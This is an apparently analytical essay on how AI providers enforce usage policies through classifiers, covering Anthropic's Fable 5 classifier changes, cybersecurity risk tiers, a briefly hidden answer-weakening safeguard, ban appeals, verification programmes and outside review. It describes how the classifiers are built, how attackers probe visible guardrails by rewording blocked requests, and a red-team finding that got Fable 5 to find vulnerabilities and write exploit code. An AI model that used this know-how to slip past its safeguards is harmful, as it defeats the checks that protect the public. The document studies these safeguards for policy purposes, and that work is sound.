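Customers got the new rules at different times. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* dates the update to 6 August for Claude's own apps and developer platform, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services to follow. In the meantime, Fable 5 might answer a question in Claude's app but not through one of those services, although the usage policy was the same.

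### What the 85% figure leaves out

A drop in fallbacks doesn't show how many harmful requests now get through. Anthropic doesn't report that number and says only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content.

The missing number matters because staff can reduce fallbacks in two ways, and users would notice the same improvement from either. Staff can make the classifier better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or they can just raise its threshold for blocking. Suppose the old classifier blocked 99.9% of harmful biology requests and 50% of harmless ones. An 85% reduction would bring the second figure down to 7.5%. If staff achieved this only by raising the threshold, the signal detection formulas that Gupta and Tanwisuth used imply that the classifier would miss about 50 in every 1,000 harmful requests, up from one. If better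 training data had improved the classifier's discrimination enough, it might still miss only one.

Anthropic says that the classifier became better at recognising subtle differences, and also depicts the update as a boundary that moved to let more requests through. Both changes probably contributed. The company may have good reason to keep the miss rate private, since attackers could use it to estimate how many attempts they would need. But without that figure, outsiders have to trust the company's claim that the revision was safe.

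The description of the 85% reduction also changed. In August, it referred to biology-related fallbacks in general. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced the next version of the model, applied it to "benign requests related to elementary biology and medical questions". If 800 of every 1,000 fallbacks had come from elementary questions and 200 from research, an 85% cut in the first group alone would leave 120 + 200 = 320 fallbacks, an overall reduction of 68%. The two descriptions agree only if nearly all the original fallbacks came from elementary questions, or if fallbacks on research requests fell by a similar share. That is possible for a classifier that started out blocking almost everything, but Anthropic hasn't published the breakdown needed to confirm it.

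### Blocks that the provider intends

Providers deliberately block some harmless requests. Anthropic's classifiers aim to stop requests that are clearly harmful and requests that could be either harmful or harmless. They also stop requests that are very likely harmless but fall within a safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin gives the provider some protection against the classifier's mistakes, because a harmful request that looks slightly safer than it is will still fall inside it. It also protects against jailbreaks, because a user who fools the classifier a little may get an answer to a question in the margin, which was probably harmless, without getting help with anything dangerous.

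Anthropic calls blocks in the margin false positives, and under the usage policy they are. But the classifier is working as its designers intended, so better training examples, the usual remedy for a misreading, may not prevent these blocks. Suppose a student asks how manufacturers make live vaccines, which involves growing the germ that the vaccine protects against. If the classifier misclassifies this as a request to grow a weapon, better examples should help. If it correctly scores the request as probably harmless but staff have chosen to block at that score, someone has to decide to accept more risk. A more accurate classifier makes that decision easier, because staff can shrink the margin without missing more harmful requests.

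According to Anthropic's help page, the company charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model has answered, including requests about biology. The charges are meant to make coordinated attacks on its guardrails more expensive. Anthropic limits them to the categories with the lowest false positive rates, but some customers must still be paying for mistaken or precautionary blocks. The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that somebody else wrote can cause a user's request to be blocked.

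A provider may also tighten enforcement against something it considers low-risk. Soon after the launch, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. When the US government learned of this, it placed export controls on the model on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time.

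Anthropic then tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the code. The company concluded that the Amazon researchers had reached a borderline behaviour inside the safety margin, and that the work was routine cyber defence. It still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July. The new classifier also blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic hadn't changed its mind about how dangerous the behaviour was, so it presumably acted more to reassure the government than because it had reinterpreted the rule.

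### Four categories of cyber use

After restoring access, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block. It sorts requests into four categories, mainly by whether the help would benefit attackers or defenders more. The list refers to exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and to penetration testing, which means attacking a system, normally with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses.

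| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, writing or debugging malware | Block all requests |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other models can't easily find | Block requests until Anthropic can limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
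| Benign use | Secure coding, fixing known vulnerabilities, reverse-engineering malware, education | Allow requests, with some accidental blocks |

The first category deliberately includes some legitimate work, which makes the rule overinclusive in Kaplow's terms. For example, Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise evading detection software, but it blocks help with this because attackers use the same methods so often.

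Security professionals do high-risk dual-use work as a normal part of their job. According to Anthropic, the legitimate cases differ from the harmful ones in who is doing the work and who authorised it. A classifier generally can't verify either from a conversation, so Anthropic blocks this work by default and handles exceptions by checking who the user is.

The low-risk category gives users the least guidance. A security analyst who wants to scan a public website can learn from the published list that Anthropic isn't very worried about such scans and expects to allow many of them, but will also block many. The analyst can't tell whether a particular request will be blocked without trying it.

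Publishing the list still helps users, who previously had only the much broader usage policy to go by. If the classifier blocks a request to fix a known vulnerability, the user can now point to the benign category and call the block a mistake. Anthropic warns, however, that the list describes intended behaviour and that the classifiers may change.

The classifiers learned these boundaries from examples and don't use the list itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety document published with Fable 5, describes a two-stage check. A probe, a small detector that monitors the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a separate trained classifier. The system combines the two results to decide whether to block. Staff trained the classifier on examples of prohibited exchanges, then added imitations of likely jailbreaks and attacks generated by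 automated testers. They gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts on its own, because these allow large-scale abuse.

### When studying malware becomes debugging it

The list prohibits "malware development, improvement, modification, or debugging" but classifies reverse engineering malware (taking it apart to learn how it works) as benign. Many cases are easy to sort. Making ransomware encrypt files faster is improvement, and finding out which files a captured sample encrypts is reverse engineering.

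Suppose an analyst runs a captured sample on an isolated computer, and the sample crashes before doing anything. The analyst asks Fable 5 why. Finding the cause of a crash is debugging in the ordinary sense, so a literal reader would block the request. A reader who considers the rule's purpose might allow it, because the analyst needs the program to run to see what it does.

A rule could try to separate analysts from criminals by allowing explanations but not repairs. It would block a request such as "fix this so that it runs". But if the model explains that the sample crashes because it looks for a folder that doesn't exist, a criminal who wrote the program can use the explanation to repair it. An analyst could send the same message and benefit from the same answer. Staff could settle the case by adding a rule that explaining crashes counts as permitted reverse engineering, but they would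 then be choosing to help some criminals in order to help analysts. Under the wider rule, they would be choosing to refuse some analysts in order to avoid helping criminals.

The category can also depend on whether the code is malware. Anthropic lists debugging in general as benign, but debugging malware is prohibited. A tool that lets a company's technicians control staff computers remotely may work much like one that lets a thief do so. If the user pastes in only the part that fails, even an expert may not be able to tell which kind of tool it came from.

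### A rule that changes without an edit

Anthropic wanted its rule on finding vulnerabilities to let defenders find and repair flaws in their own software without giving attackers an ability they couldn't get elsewhere. It therefore put a vulnerability in the high-risk category if other widely available models couldn't easily find it, and in the low-risk category otherwise.

This rule makes sense as a way to limit harm, since blocking Fable 5 achieves little if an attacker can get the same result from another model. But what the rule blocks then depends on which models other companies have released. If only Fable 5 can find a certain web browser flaw in July, a request to look for it is high-risk, and the classifier should block it. If a competitor releases a model in August that finds the flaw easily, the same request becomes low-risk, even though Anthropic hasn't changed the rule's wording.

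A trained classifier would keep enforcing the July boundary until staff relabelled its examples and retrained it. As other models improved, the classifier would block more and more requests that the written rule had moved to the low-risk category. This is the same kind of drift as in the moved election case, but here the outdated guardrail becomes too strict.

The rule is also hard to apply. When a user asks Fable 5 to check a program for flaws, the classifier has to assess the request before anyone knows what the check will find. It might reveal a simple mistake or one that would have taken a leading expert months to discover. To be certain which, someone would have to give the same program to other models, as Anthropic did after the Amazon report. Even then, they would have to decide what "easily" means. A model that finds the flaw once in 50 attempts might count as finding it easily if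 each attempt costs little.

Anthropic relaxed the restriction two months later, saying in September that Fable 5.1 could look for vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. Requests for penetration testing, or for finding flaws in compiled programs whose source code isn't available, would still go to an Opus model. Staff can apply this version more easily because it depends on the type of task rather than a comparison with other models. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic had already drawn a similar line for Opus 5, which may scan source code for vulnerabilities but hands requests for exploits to Opus 4.8. Opus 5 also answers biology questions that Fable 5 passes on, because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that area. The same usage policy therefore has different practical limits depending on which model the user picks.

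Anthropic reported that the September update would reduce cybersecurity interventions in Claude Code by about 60% per session. The same announcement described this as 60% fewer false positives, partly because Fable 5.1 could now look for vulnerabilities. But a block that the old rule required wasn't a false positive when it happened. Suppose the old classifier made 100 blocks, of which 30 were on difficult vulnerability searches that the rule prohibited and 70 were mistaken or precautionary. If the new rule permits the 30 and better training removes another 30, interventions fall by 60%, but mistaken or precautionary blocks fall only from 70 to 40, or by 43%. Because the 60% figure includes the effect of the rule change, it doesn't show how much better the classifier has become at applying a fixed rule.

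Customers' complaints gave Anthropic a commercial reason to make these changes. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that one company founder's users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions, though it doesn't quote Anthropic's internal deliberations. Complaints help show where a guardrail blocks too much, but not where it blocks too little, because someone who gets dangerous help has no reason to complain.

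### Restrictions that users couldn't see

Complaints also depend on users knowing that a guardrail has acted. At launch, Anthropic told users whenever Fable 5 passed a request about biology or cybersecurity to another model. But when a user asked for help developing the most advanced language models, Fable 5 still answered, and the system made the answer less effective without telling the user.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a critical essay, quotes the original wording in full. The restriction covered work such as building the systems that train large models and designing specialised chips. Anthropic might weaken the answers by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or using a slightly retrained version. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The launch announcement listed the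 other restrictions but not this one, which appeared only in the 319-page system card.

Researchers found the passage within hours and objected strongly. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Anthropic reversed the decision on 10 June, one day after the launch, and apologised. It would now visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and give developers who used the model through their own software a reason for the refusal.

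Anthropic argued that keeping the guardrail hidden would lead to fewer mistaken blocks. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the company explained that attackers can probe a visible guardrail by rewording a blocked request until one version gets through. To withstand this, a provider needs a wide safety margin or a very robust classifier, which takes time to build. Probing works much less well if attackers can't tell whether the guardrail has acted, so the provider can restrict a narrower set of requests. Anthropic said that it could therefore launch quickly "with very few false positives".

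The argument is reasonable up to a point, and Anthropic accepted more false positives when it made the restrictions visible. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* reports that ClaudeDevs, the company's account for developers, warned of this increase, which would last until the classifiers improved. But *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that the same reasoning should apply at least as strongly to cyberattacks and biological weapons, where Anthropic had chosen to inform users.

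The essay's main objection is that users can't report a mistaken block if the model quietly weakens its answer instead of telling them. Such reports helped improve Anthropic's earlier classifiers, according to the essay, and without them the provider loses both information about errors and much of the pressure to fix them. Outsiders also couldn't have checked the claim of "very few false positives." After the reversal, one reader commented on the essay that Fable 5 had handed over to Opus 4.8 while examining faulty mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The reader thought the answer was good and wouldn't have noticed the switch without the notice. This anecdote illustrates why a user might never suspect such a block, though it can't show how common they were.

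Secrecy also affects people the rule was never meant to cover. The boundary between developing an advanced model and studying how to make one safe is unclear, and the essay's author knew safety researchers who hesitated to use Fable 5 because they couldn't tell which side their work fell on. They could test a visible restriction by trying a request, but when the restriction is hidden, any disappointing answer might be deliberate. The restriction could therefore reduce trust in far more than 0.03% of answers.

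Outsiders still had some difficulties after the reversal. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that Claude Code recorded model switches in a separate log, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

Anthropic kept the restriction but gave an additional reason for it. In the system card, Anthropic had expressed concern about speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safety measures. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a spokesperson now also said the restriction protected the lead of the US and its allies in advanced chips and the software that runs on them. The two reasons can lead to different verdicts. Suppose an American start-up wants to make software run faster on its own unusual chip. The guardrail should perhaps block the request if the aim is to avoid speeding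 up AI development, but it should probably help if the aim is to keep an advantage over foreign adversaries. By the autumn, Anthropic's help page listed software for "certain non-standard chips" as an example of restricted work, without saying which chips count.

The critics could object to the hidden restriction only because Anthropic had disclosed it, however obscurely. The company also recorded the later change in a public changelog, although it replaced the original passage in the system card. Other revisions have no such record, including the unannounced changes that Dai and colleagues detected in OpenAI's chat models. Providers choose which revisions to publish, and they also choose the tests and the figures. Published revisions are therefore good evidence of how a rule can change after release, but not of how often providers change rules without telling anyone.

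## Appeals, exemptions and outside review

A user who thinks a guardrail has misread the rules can report the blocked request, appeal an account ban, or apply for an exemption. Each remedy has a different effect, and none requires waiting for the provider to revise the rules.

| Remedy | What it can change | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a wrongly blocked request | The rule or the guardrail, for all later users | The provider's staff, if they act on the report |
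| Appealing a ban | One account | The provider's reviewers |
| Applying for an exemption | How the guardrail treats one person or organisation from then on | The provider's reviewers, sometimes with a government |

### Reporting a block and appealing a ban

Reporting a block rarely gets the blocked request answered. Anthropic's help page on appeals covers banned accounts, warnings, and organisations whose access the company has paused, but it doesn't describe a way to appeal a decision on a single request. By the time anyone reads the report, the user has probably reworded the question or accepted a weaker model's answer. Reports are mainly useful in bulk. Staff would have a reason to add an exemption if nurses sent 400 complaints about blocked questions on overdoses, whereas a single complaint could be a fluke.

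Users may never find out whether anyone read their report. The closest published test covers harmful answers that a guardrail should have stopped, rather than requests it wrongly blocked. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers reported 20 harmful ChatGPT answers in 2025 from the account of a 13-year-old Irish user. They received one reply in two weeks, and it didn't identify which report it was answering. The test used one account and one reporting form, so reports of wrongly blocked requests may be handled better or worse.

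Anthropic has made firmer commitments about reports of missed violations than about wrong blocks. When it restored Fable 5 in July 2026, it invited security researchers to submit suspected jailbreaks through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws, and said it was creating a team to watch the main submission channels around the clock. This partly makes up for the lack of complaints from people who get dangerous help. In the same announcement, the company promised only to keep refining its classifiers to address wrong blocks.

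An appeal can reverse a ban. The user logs in to the banned account and fills in a form, and Anthropic's Safeguards Team investigates. The same team designs the systems that detect violations, so the review is less independent than one by a higher court. Users can also dispute a warning by email. For developers who build products on Claude, a warning reflects the amount of violating behaviour across the whole account, so they may have no single request whose meaning they can dispute.

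A successful appeal restores the account but doesn't necessarily change the rule. Suppose a provider bans a novelist for writing a jailer who torments a prisoner played by Claude, and a reviewer decides on appeal that the scene was fiction, not abuse. The guardrail will still flag the next novelist who writes a similar scene, unless someone relabels the case and retrains the guardrail on it or adds a line to the operational rules.

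OpenAI promises even less about the process. Its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says the company "may" tell users why it acted against them and "may reassess" if they appeal. It commits only to reversing the action if the appeal succeeds. A user who doesn't know which rule was applied has to guess what to argue, which is especially difficult when the rule has two defensible readings.

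### Anthropic's ban and appeal figures

Anthropic publishes its totals every six months. The percentages below are calculated from its rounded figures.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturns as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3% | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5% | 3% |
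| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 4% | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3% | 11% |

The figures in the last column don't show how often Anthropic misread its own policy, or that its reading got much worse in 2026.

Many bans have nothing to do with Anthropic's Usage Policy. The company's February and August 2025 reports mention only violations of that policy, while its January and July 2026 reports add breaches of the terms of service and the supported regions policy. Anthropic may have started counting more kinds of ban, or just described the same count more fully. Either way, the recent totals include people banned for reasons unrelated to what they asked Claude to do.

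Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) gives an example of such a breach. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train rival models on them. Thousands of accounts are too few to explain the total of 11.4 million, but banning someone for opening a fake account doesn't depend on the meaning of "harass".

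Rules about location can be ambiguous too. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports complaints from users who lost their accounts after proving their identity with Russian documents. Anthropic's help page lists creating an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban, but a passport shows citizenship, not location. A Russian citizen living in Berlin could reasonably argue that the rule doesn't apply to them. If Anthropic overturned the ban on appeal, that would count the same as overturning a ban for a misjudged role-play.

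Some wrong bans involve no interpretation of a rule. In the OpenAI forum thread *Account Deactivated*, the company's support staff acknowledge that a technical problem wrongly deactivated some accounts. OpenAI also deactivates accounts when users don't complete a required identity or age check. A similar technical fault at Anthropic would raise its overturn rate even if no one had misread a rule.

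This makes the jump from 3% to 11% hard to explain. Suppose the older kinds of ban produced the same numbers of appeals and overturns in early 2026 as in late 2025, and a new kind of ban, perhaps for fake accounts, produced the rest. The new bans would account for 346,000 appeals and 40,300 overturns, a rate of about 12%, which would bring the overall rate to 11% even though the rate for the older kinds stayed at 3%. More lenient reviewers, or a burst of careless bans that the company later corrected, could also have raised the overall rate.

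Only 3% to 5% of banned users appeal, and they aren't a random sample. People who run fake accounts in bulk may not bother, and innocent people may give up or never see the form. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won in the first half of 2026, 42,000 users were wrongly banned. If the people who didn't appeal would have won as often as those who did, the number was about 1.2 million.

Anthropic doesn't publish the reasons for its overturns. About 106 of every 1,000 appeals succeeded in early 2026, but the published totals don't show how many of those involved a guardrail misreading a message. It could be all 106, or only 16, with the other 90 coming from users who had appeared to be in an unsupported country or had their accounts stolen. A breakdown by rule would help, and Anthropic already provides something similar for child safety. Of the 15,079 reports it made to the US clearing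 house for child exploitation in that period, 12,614 came from matching known images and 2,018 from a classifier that recognises new ones.

Even a full breakdown would omit most of a guardrail's decisions. Anthropic describes bans under the Usage Policy as a response to repeated violations, so one doubtful verdict shouldn't lead to a ban. The user whose question about protein went to a weaker model had nothing to appeal, and the table doesn't include that mistake.

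Comparable totals from other chatbot providers are hard to find. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives the number of government requests for user data and of child safety reports, but no totals for bans or appeals. The company publishes complaint data in separate spreadsheets that cover only the European Union.

Online platforms provide a rough comparison. The European Commission reports that EU users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since the current law took effect, and that platforms reversed 30% of them. That is almost three times Anthropic's latest rate, but the two rates cover a different mix of decisions, so they don't show that platforms misread their rules three times as often. The Commission's figure includes decisions about individual posts, which a reviewer can quickly reread beside the rule, while a ban may depend on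 months of private conversations or on signs of fraud that the user never sees.

### Deciding by who is asking

Exemptions supply facts that a guardrail can't get from the request, such as whether someone checking a program for flaws is a defender or an attacker. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) collects evidence about a person or organisation in advance and relaxes the cyber guardrails for those it approves. In October 2026, Anthropic replaced the programme's single level of access with three tiers, which cover its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

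| Tier | Work it is for | Who can apply | Main evidence | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Proof of identity, a description of the work, basic account security | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Professional credentials or past work, background checks, stricter account security | Two weeks |
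| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow | None |

The threshold formula from the first section shows why knowing who the user is can settle a case. Suppose 5% of unverified users who want help confirming a vulnerability are attackers, compared with 0.1% of verified ones, and the guardrail blocks any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. It will block requests from the first group and allow those from the second, even though the messages and the rule are the same. Anthropic doesn't say how it adjusts the guardrails for each tier, but any method that considers the user's identity should have a similar effect.

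The programme also helps the analyst who wants to know why captured malware crashes. Under the public list, this request might count as prohibited debugging or permitted reverse engineering. Defense Access explicitly covers malware analysis, so an approved analyst has a much stronger case for getting an answer.

But the boundaries between tiers are also unclear. Confirming a vulnerability falls under Defense Access and writing exploits under Red Team Access, yet the surest way to confirm a flaw may be to write a small exploit for it. Anthropic tells approved users who are still blocked to check that their work falls within their tier, so these users have to interpret the tiers themselves. It also warns them to expect some mistaken blocks.

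Much of the evidence concerns the applicant's profession, but the guardrail's decision depends on the purpose of a particular request. In-house and government teams applying for Red Team Access come closest to showing that purpose, because they must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. However, a team confirms this only once, when it applies, so if a member asks for help with a particular server months later, the guardrail still can't check whether the owner agreed. Participants must normally let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse afterwards.

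The requirements also exclude some honest people. Individuals, however experienced, can apply only for Defense Access. A testing firm needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and recent evidence of its work, unless it has accreditation, an industry membership or credit for a published vulnerability. Two skilled people who founded a company six months ago and have none of those credentials would fail. Anthropic has turned the vague standard of trustworthiness into precise rules that are underinclusive in Kaplow's terms.

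An unsuccessful applicant can reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence, but the same company reviews the new application, so this is not an appeal to someone else. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies. The Usage Policy applies in full at every tier, so a dispute about its meaning can arise again here, and the user could lose the whole exemption rather than one answer.

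At the top tier, Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government. A company that tests power grids in Germany would presumably need approval from the US government as well as from its client. Reviews for the other two tiers differ in length, and Anthropic mentions no government role in them.

A government can also disagree with the provider about the guardrail itself, as happened before the suspension of Fable 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) report that the government cited national security, whereas Anthropic considered the behaviour borderline.

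Anthropic attributes part of the difficulty to the lack of an agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak is. It has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores each jailbreak on four points: how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Two organisations could still score the same jailbreak differently, but they could see whether they disagreed about the danger or the facts.

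### Rights to reasons and review in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act gives some users a legal right to an explanation and a second decision. A company that stores users' content must give reasons when it removes the content or suspends an account. If the company relies on its own terms, it must identify the term and explain why the content breaks it. Online platforms, which also spread users' content to the public, must let people complain free of charge for at least six months after the decision, and can't leave the outcome entirely to software. A user who is still unhappy can take the dispute to a certified body outside the courts, but its decision doesn't bind the platform.

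These duties matter for ambiguous policies because most disputes are about platforms' own rules. According to the European Commission, 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced their own terms and conditions. A statement of reasons also gives users a specific reason to contest. Someone whose bleak war poem was removed for "glorifying violence" can argue that the poem doesn't glorify it.

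It is less clear what these rights mean for chatbot users. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its web search, the company's developer forum, the first version of the video generator Sora, and a catalogue of GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT that users build and share. It says users may challenge "certain" moderation decisions. Anthropic reports on only some aspects of Claude.ai and doesn't list them, but they appear to include web search, since the company counts web addresses that its search provider blocks on Anthropic's instructions.

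Suppose a history teacher publishes a GPT that explains the origins of racial slurs, and OpenAI removes it from the catalogue. The teacher has lost an audience, like someone whose post is removed from a social network, so the rights to receive reasons and to complain probably apply. But most of a chatbot guardrail's decisions are about private chats. If ChatGPT refuses to discuss the same slurs in one, the teacher probably has neither right, because nobody has published anything.

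The EU has since placed ChatGPT under stricter supervision, but mainly as a search engine. In August 2026, the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced ChatGPT's designation as a "very large online search engine", a status for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists these as risk assessments, risk reduction measures, independent audits, data access for researchers, and transparency reports. None of these duties lets users challenge a blocked answer.

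They could still help outsiders find out how the guardrails work. Researchers vetted by regulators can request internal data to study systemic risks, such as harm to public health or elections, and to judge whether OpenAI's countermeasures are adequate. Earlier auditors had to infer this from outside the company. Vermeulen and Lemoine consider it unsettled whether the ordinary chat function is covered, since it doesn't always search the web. They argue that it might count as a "related system", in which case OpenAI would have to assess its risks.

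Outside bodies have already decided many social media disputes. The DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* counts tens of thousands of eligible disputes and decisions across five of these bodies. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, had issued more than 1,500 decisions by the end of August 2025. Its *Transparency Report* (2025) states that over three-quarters of those decisions went against the platform.

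That figure, like Anthropic's, is a poor measure of misreading, but for a different reason. According to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*, the centre also rules for the user when the platform doesn't send it the disputed content. If, for example, 1,150 of 1,500 decisions went against the platform and 700 of those were wins by default, the centre would have read the content in only 800 cases and disagreed with the platform in 450 of them, or 56%.

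The problem is worse for account suspensions. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) says that platforms are "unable or unwilling" to provide the content in the vast majority of these cases. The user may win, but nobody outside the company has checked whether it interpreted its rule correctly. A dispute over a banned chatbot account would face the same obstacle, and the content would often be private conversations that the user might not want to share either.

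### A board that interprets a platform's rules

Meta's Oversight Board comes closer to a court, because it publishes its reasons. The board began work in 2020 and consists of academics, journalists and other public figures. It checks selected decisions on Facebook, Instagram and Threads against Meta's policies, values and human rights commitments, according to the board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. Meta must carry out the board's ruling on a case, but Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* notes that the board's recommendations for changing the rules aren't binding.

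The Oversight Board long dealt only with individual posts. In June 2026 it published its first decision about a banned account, an Instagram account with over 70,000 followers that was used to threaten a journalist. *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case* describes how Meta first removed a post that insulted the journalist. It acted on two others, which showed a bullseye over her face, only after a second review, and then disabled the account. Those two posts clearly break a ban on threats under any reading, so Meta more likely overlooked them at first than interpreted the policy differently.

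In *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Oversight Board agreed with Meta's ban but raised concerns about due process in how the company disables accounts, and set out principles for Meta and other platforms. The digital rights group SMEX notes that the board drew on more than 750 public comments and on years of complaints from people who had lost their accounts. The board could use an easy case to examine the whole procedure, whereas an ordinary appeal decides only whether one user gets an account back.

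The Oversight Board's next account case, *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), published on 2 December, involves a question of meaning. It concerns an Instagram account whose profile picture was a historic photograph of Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders. The account's name included a racial slur, and it had posted nothing else. Two users reported it for hateful conduct, but the human reviewer found that it violated a different policy, on dangerous organisations.

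Meta told the board that it would have removed the photograph from an ordinary post. As a profile picture, Meta argued, the image showed the account's purpose and therefore signalled support for a banned organisation. This may well be right, particularly given the name. But a history museum could also use an old photograph as its profile picture, and a guardrail that treated every such picture as support would ban the museum. The board has to say how much context a reviewer needs before closing a whole account over one element of its profile.

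The account's owner never appealed. Meta itself referred the case because it found such profiles hard to assess. Appeals cover only the questions that angry users choose to raise, but a provider that knows its rule is unclear can ask for a ruling directly. That ruling can guide many later decisions if the provider adopts it.

Meta usually adopts the Oversight Board's advice. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, reports that Meta has answered 326 recommendations. The company has implemented about 75% of them, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. Meta funds the board through a trust, so the board is more independent than an internal appeals team but less independent than a court.

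The board is also slow and hears few cases. Meta closed the Romanian account in February 2026, and the board announced ten months later that it would consider the case. That is too slow to help someone who needs an answer today, though tolerable for settling what a rule should mean next year.

The appeal pages of Anthropic and OpenAI mention no body comparable to Meta's board. An AI provider could set one up, but privacy would be a bigger problem than it is for Meta's board, which can describe a public profile picture in detail and invite public comments. To explain why a guardrail was wrong to block a conversation about someone's suicidal thoughts, a board would need the user's consent or would have to remove so much detail that readers might not be able to tell which facts decided the case.
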